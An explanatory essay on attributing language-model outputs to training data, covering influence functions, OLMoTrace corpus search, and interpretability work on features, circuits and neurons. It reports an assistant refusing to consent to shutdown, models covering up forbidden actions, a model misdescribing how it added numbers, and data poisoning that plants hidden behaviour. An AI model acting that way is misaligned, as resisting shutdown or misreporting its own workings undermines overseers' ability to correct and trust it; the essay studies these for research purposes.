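In the study's best-known query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant declines, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and another was about a coalition crisis in Israel. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew prepare to leave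 their computer, Hal, who would like them to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. These passages share few words with the query, but they are about a wish to go on living or a fear of being left behind.

Larger models showed the same shift towards meaning in programming, in mathematical reasoning and across languages. Grosse and colleagues also found that when a model plays a role, the influential texts are mostly examples or descriptions of similar behaviour. They conclude that the model is more likely to be imitating what it has seen than doing sophisticated planning. This is useful to a developer worried by an assistant that objects to being shut down. A search for the assistant's words would not have turned up the scene with Hal.

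The results also showed a weakness in the models, since a text had a noticeable influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. So a sentence like "Bamako is the capital of Mali" should do little to help a model complete "The capital of Mali is".

A human reader has to judge whether a man in a desert and an AI facing shutdown share a theme, and people find themes easily. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed passages with more influence. They calculated influence for only some of the parameters in each layer. The reply about shutdown came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the calculation covered only the pretrained model, so it does not show how much fine-tuning contributed.

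### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

Chang and colleagues searched an entire pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through the English part of C4, which by their count holds over 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They stored a compressed gradient for every passage, which took up 87 terabytes.

Their queries were 5,415 facts, each written as a sentence to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". For each fact, they retrieved the ten highest-ranked passages with TrackStar and with each of two ordinary search methods that don't use the model, BM25 and Gecko. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and Gecko ranks them by similarity of meaning.

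They used another language model to judge whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. In a check by hand, 13% of the passages it had accepted did not state the fact, and 11% of those it had rejected did. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
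|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without R | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar without R, and with gradient lengths included | 1.5% | +0.04% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer over two and a half times as much. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%. A document that could be cited for an answer is therefore often different from one that makes the model more likely to give it.

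The details of the method matter a great deal. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, did fairly well when Chang and colleagues had it pick out correct sentences from among 300 wrong ones per fact. When it had to search all 19.6 million sentences, it almost never found a correct one.

Many influential passages that don't state the fact are still connected to it in an understandable way. A model asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema can use a passage that mentions his birth in Amsterdam. When a model was asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have learned to associate the name with Ethiopia and guessed its capital. Other passages seem to make an answer more likely in general. A page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" could well push a model towards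 answering "English" to any question about a language.

Some results were irrelevant. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded came from a podcast about comics. TrackStar also found fewer relevant passages for the most common facts. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned these facts early, so the passages it learned them from produced almost no gradient by the end of training. If so, any method that uses only the finished model will tend to miss the sources of the facts the model learned best.

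They also traced 1,592 answers marked wrong. For 28.5% of these, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer, often because the answer was acceptable. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. For most of the rest, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from fragments.

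There are two reasons to doubt this measure of influence. The effect of one training step on a passage depends mainly on how well the passage's gradient matches the query's, which is close to what TrackStar calculates, so the test favours TrackStar over BM25. The test also measures the effect of training on a passage once more, whereas leave-one-out concerns the effect of never having trained on it.

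In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking with a similar test on a small model trained on Wikipedia. One step on BM25's top ten texts changed the probability of the model's output by 57% on average, compared with 9% for TrackStar. They left out the part of TrackStar that depends on the queries and counted changes in either direction, so the two studies are not strictly comparable. Their own method reverses the usual calculation by training one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then looking for the training texts whose loss differs most between the copies. A step on the texts it found changed the probability by 78%.

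As models improve, they also seem to rely more on texts that state the fact. Chang and colleagues trained models of three sizes, and TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often for larger models and for models further along in training. At 8 billion parameters, there was still a wide gap between the passages that stated a fact and those that most influenced the model.

### Using influence to choose training data

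Some researchers now want to use these calculations during training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out which properties make a text influential and turn them into general rules for selecting data. Unlike a ranking of documents, which applies to one training run, such rules could also work on a new corpus.

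Their main example is a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting the most influential half reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores reflected common function words and stray unusual tokens as well as real toxicity. Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens, subtracted the same tokens' influence on harmless text, and trained new models with a penalty on the roughly 2% of tokens that remained. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

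This is a good result for influence functions, but it came only after a person worked out why the first scores were misleading. Matlin and colleagues point out that a text's past influence is a poor guide to its future value, because a model that has already learned from a text may gain nothing from similar text. They accept that their proposal fails if rules derived from influence do not beat cheaper filters once developers count the full cost of finding the rules.

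## The view that the corpus should be open and searchable

If a developer has published its training data, searching that data for the words of an answer takes far less computation than calculating influence. The main advocate of this approach is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that develops the Olmo models. It runs a search tool that anyone can use.

Ettinger and colleagues argue that much of what people need to understand or change a model can't be seen in its finished form, so they released intermediate copies of Olmo 3 and its training code along with the data. Many other developers release only the parameters. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, points out that outsiders can't audit the data behind such models. He cites Anthropic research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a large model. With an open corpus, someone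 who suspected a particular trigger phrase could at least search for it.

### How OLMoTrace works

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's search tool, which highlights passages in an Olmo model's response that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from pretraining, mid-training and post-training.

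Scanning all this text for every response would take far too long, so Ai2 prepares an index in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. If the whole corpus were "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list would be:

- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

Suppose a response contains "the cat slept". The program finds where the phrase belongs in the sorted list by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. The phrase isn't there, but it would come between the last two entries. In a sorted list, the entry that shares the longest beginning with a phrase is always right next to the phrase's place. Here the entry before it shares "the cat" and the entry after it shares only "the", so the longest match is "the cat". Even with trillions of entries, this takes only about 40 halvings.

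The program does this from every token of the response at once and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. A match has to begin and end with whole words and can't run past the end of a sentence.

Most of the remaining matches are everyday phrases. To find the distinctive ones, the program multiplies together how common each token is in the training data:

score of a passage = frequency of token 1 × frequency of token 2 × …

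A low score means the passage is long, contains rare words, or both. Four tokens that each make up 1 in 100 of the corpus's tokens have a score of 1 in 100 million, while two tokens that each make up 1 in 100,000 have a score of 1 in 10 billion, so the shorter passage ranks as more distinctive. The program keeps the lowest-scoring passages, one for every 20 tokens of the response. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest passages, but the documents this led to were less relevant.

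For each passage it keeps, the program retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents, then ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's response together as the query.

Liu and colleagues timed the search and retrieval on 98 responses averaging 458 tokens, and found that it took 4.46 seconds per response on a machine with no graphics processors. They also had GPT-4o rate the documents for relevance, after checking that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five as on topic, and the rest as about something else or too general to be useful.

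### What people have found with it

Liu and colleagues suggest using the tool to check facts. An Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the search found documents containing the same words, often with a link to the original web page. The user still has to judge whether the page is reliable. In another example, the model wrote a Tolkien-style story with the line "I'm going on an adventure", which also occurs in a piece of hobbit fan fiction.

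The most useful example is a false statement by the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, reported in *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025). The model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the wrong date in post-training examples, which plausibly explain the error because the pretraining data was unlikely to lead the model to name August 2023. Ai2 then removed text containing such dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. Liu doesn't report whether the larger model still made the mistake, which would have been a better test of the explanation.

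Matches are harder to interpret when the model does mathematics. An Olmo model correctly solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The line of its solution that calculates this number, 210, appears word for word in the post-training data, and Liu suggests that the model could easily have memorised it. But the match covers only that line and doesn't show how the model determined that the problem required this calculation.

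GeekWire reports a similar case, in which Anthropic traced how its Claude model adds 36 and 59 to complex processes inside the model. Ai2 later found the same sum, with the answer 95, several times in its own training data. GeekWire took this to mean that the model may simply have repeated an answer it had seen. However, Ai2 searched the data behind Olmo, not Claude's training data. A model that has memorised a sum may also be able to add, and researchers with an open corpus could test this by asking for sums that never occur in it.

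### Counting how often something occurs

The same index can count phrases. All the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the sorted list, so the program only has to find the first and the last. Counting is useful because a fact that appears 10,000 times in the corpus has no single source, but the count may still explain why the model learned it.

Researchers can also use phrase counts to study text from models whose training data is secret. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes work by Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University on self-published bestsellers. The group looked for expressions that occur in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large collection of web pages. Such expressions covered 41.6% of the text in bestsellers that an AI detector had flagged, 37.2% in bestsellers with no detected AI text, and 19.1%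 in prize-winning or nominated literature. The group concludes that AI-heavy bestsellers borrow more from earlier books. But the two kinds of bestseller differ much less from each other than from the literary books, so genre probably matters more here than AI does. Ai2 also notes that a rare match doesn't prove where a phrase came from.

Facts are harder to count than phrases because people can word the same fact in many ways. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used a program that recognises people, places and things under their various names. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough, since in a sample of 300 documents they checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained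 something relevant.

Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Human annotators, who had the background text in front of them, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that the model's lower accuracy on rare facts wasn't due to harder questions.

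To test whether the documents caused the knowledge, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained another after removing the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents in the full corpus but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Because the researchers removed all the documents for a question together, the test can't show how much any one of them contributed.

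These models are now old, and today's know far more. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that models still fail persistently on facts that are rare in their training data.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) directly controlled how often facts appeared in the training data. They retrained a small Olmo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, mixing in texts about invented but realistic things so that the model could not have learned these facts anywhere else. Every 1,000 updates, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often the texts would appear next. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about the invented facts correctly, although this experiment had changed only about one token in 8,000.

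In the same training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk added the correct answers to some benchmark questions. Four copies raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. They could compare the result with the original model because Ai2 had published its data and recipe. The best argument for openness may be that it lets researchers run experiments that test causes, which a search can't do.

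### A match is not a cause

Ai2 accepts the main objection to searching, that a match doesn't show that the document affected the answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence for it. Hanna Hajishirzi, who directs language research at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

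That intuition is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but much weaker for a common phrase. When Willison asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, the result included false claims that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but none of the documents it highlighted were related to him. The model may have produced the false claims by combining several texts, in which case no document contains them.

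A search can also miss texts that did affect the answer, because a paraphrase or a translation leaves no exact match. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), a separate group based mainly at Google, showed that this can happen even when a model reproduces a text exactly. They found 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted every exact copy of them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages.

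For some of these passages, the data contained near-copies that differed by a few words, and for others it contained shorter fragments. Some were predictable, such as a sequence of numbers. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the new model completed only about 1%. So most of the passages had sources in the corpus, but a search for the full 50 tokens would not have found them.

A person could exploit this weakness. The same researchers fine-tuned models on specially constructed texts, such as many short, overlapping fragments of a chosen passage, until the models could reproduce the whole passage. No training text contained a long enough part of the passage for the usual search to count it as a match.

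### A test with invented articles

Nobody knows the true sources in a real corpus, so it is hard to measure how well a search finds them. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem by building FakeWiki, a collection of encyclopaedia articles that three language models wrote about people, places and ideas that do not exist. Removing near-duplicates and anything that seemed to be real left 3,537 articles. The researchers then further trained nine existing models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and asked the models questions about them.

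Each article also had several variants. Some were paraphrases, which counted as correct sources. Others were decoys, which kept the topic, the name and much of the wording but left out or changed the facts needed to answer the questions, so a method that only looks for similar text should rank them highly.

Li and colleagues compared eleven search methods, most of which match texts by meaning, with two of their own. One, SteerFuse, combines a search by meaning with a comparison of the model's internal activity. The other is a ranker, a small network that they trained on answers with known sources and tested on articles left out of that training. The table shows how often each method ranked a true source in its top ten documents, averaged over the nine models.

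| Form of the question | Best of the eleven search methods | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| With words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

Even for plain questions, the best search method missed the source over 40% of the time. This figure is generous to search because Li and colleagues picked the best of eleven methods separately for each model and form of question. With indirect questions, which share few words with the article and may require several steps of reasoning, every method usually failed.

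The two methods that compare only words almost never found the source for the two models with 8 billion parameters. This result probably understates how well word search can work, because these methods measure how much of their wording two texts share overall. A short answer therefore scores low against a long article, even if every word of the answer comes from that article. Li and colleagues did not test OLMoTrace or BM25, which look for particular phrases or words and might well have done better.

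The ranker's results may also be hard to repeat on a real corpus. The ranker had to learn from thousands of answers with known sources, which developers would have to create by planting invented documents in their own training data. It also chose among the variants of a few thousand articles, while OLMoTrace searches billions of documents, many of which state the same fact. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

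## The view that the explanation lies inside the model

Influence scores and corpus searches both require the training data, which most developers keep secret. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model, requires only the model. Its supporters reason that once training is over, the data can affect an answer only through the model's parameters. They conclude that a researcher who understood how the model uses those parameters to do something would understand that ability without knowing the training data.

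Anthropic wrote in 2023 that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it results in the behaviour they see. If they knew why, they could tell whether the model in Amodei's example had memorised a sentence or combined two facts when it named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas.

### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Much of a model's calculation takes place in neurons, small units that each combine many inputs into one number. Neurons in language models often respond to several kinds of text that seem unrelated, and one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make a model harder to interpret than it would be if every neuron stood for one concept.

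The usual explanation is superposition. A model needs more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept, or feature, as a combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. Suppose a model has only two neurons and has to represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Poetry | 0 | 1 |
| Cars | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In a simple example, neuron 1 responds to the unrelated concepts of cats and cars, and neuron 2 responds to cars and poetry. If both neurons are at 0.7, the text could be about cars, or about both cats and poetry. Cars are the better guess because any one concept is absent from most texts, so two unrelated concepts rarely appear together. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues explain that this rarity, or sparsity, allows a model to tell overlapping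 features apart.

A sparse autoencoder applies the same principle. It is a small network that turns the activity of the neurons, *x*, into a longer list of feature strengths, *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. In its basic form:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

rebuilt x = Df + c

loss = (difference between x and rebuilt x)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

Training adjusts W, D, b and c. Each column of D is the combination of neurons that belongs to one feature, like a row of the table above. The first part of the loss penalises poor rebuilding and the second penalises the use of many features, with λ setting the balance. In the example, the cars feature at strength 1 rebuilds the activity perfectly, and so do the cats and poetry features together at 0.7 each. The first solution has a penalty of λ and the second 1.4λ, so training favours the cars feature.

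The researchers choose the number of features, but not what each one stands for. They label each feature afterwards by reading the texts in which it is most active. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

### Tracing an answer from feature to feature

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) set out to trace this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder, trained to reproduce the neurons' output to later layers, so that its 30 million features can replace the neurons.

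For each prompt, they ran this replacement model alongside the original. Wherever the features failed to reproduce the original activity, they added the missing part back as an "error" that nobody can interpret. They also copied the original's attention and held it fixed. The effects on each feature then simply add up:

effect of feature A on feature B = strength of A × weight of the connection from A to B

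Finally, they removed the features that hardly affected the answer and grouped similar ones by hand. The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, shows which features in the prompt activated which others as the model produced its answer.

The graph for the Dallas question contains the two-step route that Amodei described, in which "Texas" and "capital" features together lead to "Austin". The model used a shortcut alongside this route.

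The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, "Texas" weakened as well, "capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas could not have produced that answer, so this is good evidence that Claude uses the state as an intermediate step.

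### How Claude adds, and how it explains its adding

The same method showed how Claude adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the size of the result by combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". Another group works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. To learn what each feature did, Lindsey and colleagues recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

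Ai2 found the same sum, with its answer, in the Olmo training data. Claude may well have seen the sum too, but the features that produced its answer are also used for many other sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was even active in scientific references. In one, the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

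The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The graph instead showed the rough estimate and the table of last digits, as did the graph the researchers computed for the longer conversation.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding formed as training adjusted its parameters towards correct predictions. If so, the texts behind its explanations may be quite different from those behind its ability to add, and a model's own account of how it does something is poor evidence of either.

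A circuit, a set of connected features that carry out one computation, can also explain an error that has no source document. Claude's "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Claude declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays. When Lindsey and colleagues boosted the features for known names and answers, it named a seemingly random sport. The same thing can happen without intervention, as when Claude recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a famous paper that other people wrote. OLMoTrace found no relevant document for the false biography that Willison got from Olmo 3. A similar circuit might explain it, though nobody has traced one.

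### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what happens in the model. Some of the gaps arise because the graphs hold the model's attention fixed. When Claude gives the opposite of "small", for instance, one important step seems to work by changing where the model attends. Many of the interventions also needed features to be far stronger than normal. In the experiments on names, Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

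A plausible explanation may also be wrong. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe similar results with AI, where sparse autoencoders and several other methods have produced convincing explanations of networks that had random parameters and so had learned nothing. Even experiments that interfere with the network can mislead in this way. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

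The Dallas experiment holds up fairly well against this criticism. Its prediction was a particular answer, Sacramento, and a random network has not learned any capitals. A label based only on a few texts in which a feature is active is much weaker evidence.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. If he is right, sparse autoencoders and replacement models would be less necessary. Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, helped establish the older view while at OpenAI but now thinks he and his colleagues misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, he concluded that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share.

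InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, but with the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that they start to combine unrelated things.

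Cammarata's estimate for language models is much higher than earlier ones. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a recent language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He admits that this figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and what one considers a single job.

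Cammarata also followed neurons through training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated functions, even though the second developed from the first.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested the claim on another Qwen model. Each time the model predicted a token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in its main layers. The loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Researchers can therefore ignore most of the activity at any one moment and still account for most of the model's performance. This doesn't show that the model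 could do without 92% of its neurons, because different neurons are weak at different moments.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. But the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart from text that activates, for example, a neuron for Colorado. Simulating a neuron's activity token by token is a harder test. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted the simulated activity, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, though only for strong activity. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

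*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), based on work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, provides some support from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

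Critics doubt that this makes large models much easier to understand. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a readable neuron is only one part of a circuit.

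A more specific reply came from testingthewaters (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* praises the Goodfire studies but argues that everything depends on which texts the researchers examined. The original aim of reverse-engineering models was to explain unexpected behaviour and, if possible, to anticipate it. An explanation that works on ordinary text may fail on the inputs where such behaviour occurs. testingthewaters would like the same tests run on nonsense text, on puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt, on strange tokens that make models malfunction, and on prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A good explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

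This objection seems right to me as far as it goes, 

and it applies equally to sparse autoencoders, whose features also get their labels from whatever texts the researchers happen to read. Neither Goodfire study has settled it.

### A turn towards practical problems

The laboratories that did the most to develop this research have meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

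Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than failure. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can learn less by reading what a model writes. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why. They may need only a reliable way to tell what the model was representing when it acted, rather than a full circuit.

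Such tools can work without the training data. A 2026 study on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes NLAs, which put a model's internal activity into ordinary language. AI agents used NLAs to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. They found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and did not need to see the data that had caused the misbehaviour. Finding the cause this way may be enough for someone who has to decide whether a model is safe to release.

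### What a circuit leaves out

Someone who wants to correct the training data needs to know more. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 is active in sums, tables and journal references, and any of these could have helped create it. But the model may equally have learned the feature from school arithmetic and later reused it for references. Two models trained on different texts could end up with much the same circuit, and nothing in the circuit would show which texts produced it. Some researchers therefore use features and circuits to search the training data.

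A model's internals do give some hints about the stage of training at which it learned something. Lindsey and colleagues found very few features for refusing requests when they trained their feature-finding tool only on pretraining text. They suggest that Claude learned about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connected these to a general tendency to refuse. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals and likewise found that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already did. Neither result identifies the documents involved.

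Even a developer with full access to the model and its training may not find the origin of a behaviour. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic searched its training for the cause of biased reasoning by Claude Mythos 5 and could not identify a single root cause. Such reasoning has become less common in its models over time. Anthropic suspects, with some evidence, that changes to the reinforcement learning and alignment training caused this decline, but it has not traced the reasoning to particular training examples.

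## The view that the model's internals can be used to read its data

Some researchers pick out something inside a model, such as an attention pattern or the representation of a concept, and work out which training data strengthened it. They need both the model's parameters and its training data, so most of this work uses small or fully open models.

### From a component to the texts that formed it

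In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the origin of induction heads. A language model's attention is divided among many small units called heads, and an induction head continues patterns that occurred earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Maigret" and "Inspector" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Maigret". In general, after the sequence A B … A, it makes B more likely, even if A and B are random tokens.

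To measure how well a head does this, Chen, Luo and Pan repeat a random block of tokens and record how much the head's output favours the token that came next the first time. If this number is f, the influence of a training text z on the head is:

influence of z on the head = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the usual influence formula with f in place of the query's loss. The minus sign makes the result positive when extra weight on z would strengthen the head. The gradients and the approximate Hessian cover only the head's own parameters. This greatly reduces the computation but leaves out any effect a text has on the head through other parts of the model.

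They tested the method on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. First they located the period of training in which an induction head forms. For the smallest model, this period lasted about 1,000 updates and covered about a million passages. They scored every passage and repeated the training, either ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring passages, roughly a tenth of the total, or adding extra copies of them. Without these passages, the head formed later or more weakly, and with extra copies it formed sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random passages made hardly any difference.

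Many of the influential passages look like rubbish. They include XML files with long coded strings for colour settings, database rows, mathematical documents in LaTeX markup, and the letters "Aczg" repeated many times. Someone choosing good training text by eye would probably reject much of this, but it gives a model plenty of practice at continuing a repeated pattern. Short repetitions are only part of the explanation, because the head gained less when Chen, Luo and Pan added other texts with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences.

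Researchers had long suspected that induction heads help models learn from the prompt, such as from a few worked examples, because the heads and this ability tend to appear together. Chen, Luo and Pan measured the ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the first 50. Removing the influential passages weakened both the heads and the ability, and adding copies of those passages strengthened both. They call this direct causal evidence of the link. It is better evidence than a correlation, but repetitive text could also have improved the model's use of the prompt through other components. They accept that such hidden causes remain possible.

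The heads eventually became about equally strong with or without the influential passages. An induction head continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the passages in the period they studied. The influential passages were also spread evenly through training, with no burst just before the head appeared. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the head develops gradually as training text accumulates, and that the influential passages mainly affect how quickly this happens.

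Chen, Luo and Pan also used the results to make new training data. They took the 2,000 passages that most influenced the smallest model and gave them to another AI model, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes. For the 160-million-parameter model, patterns found with the smallest model raised the score by 9.8%, while patterns found with the 160-million-parameter model itself raised it by only 2.6%. Developers might therefore be able to use a small model to find useful data for a bigger one. The researchers also calculated influence for Olmo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them, so nobody has tested whether the method finds causes at that size.

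### Concepts in place of wordings

Developers usually care more about traits such as malice or flattery than about single attention heads. An ordinary influence calculation starts from one response that shows the trait, so it also picks up training texts related to anything else the response mentions.

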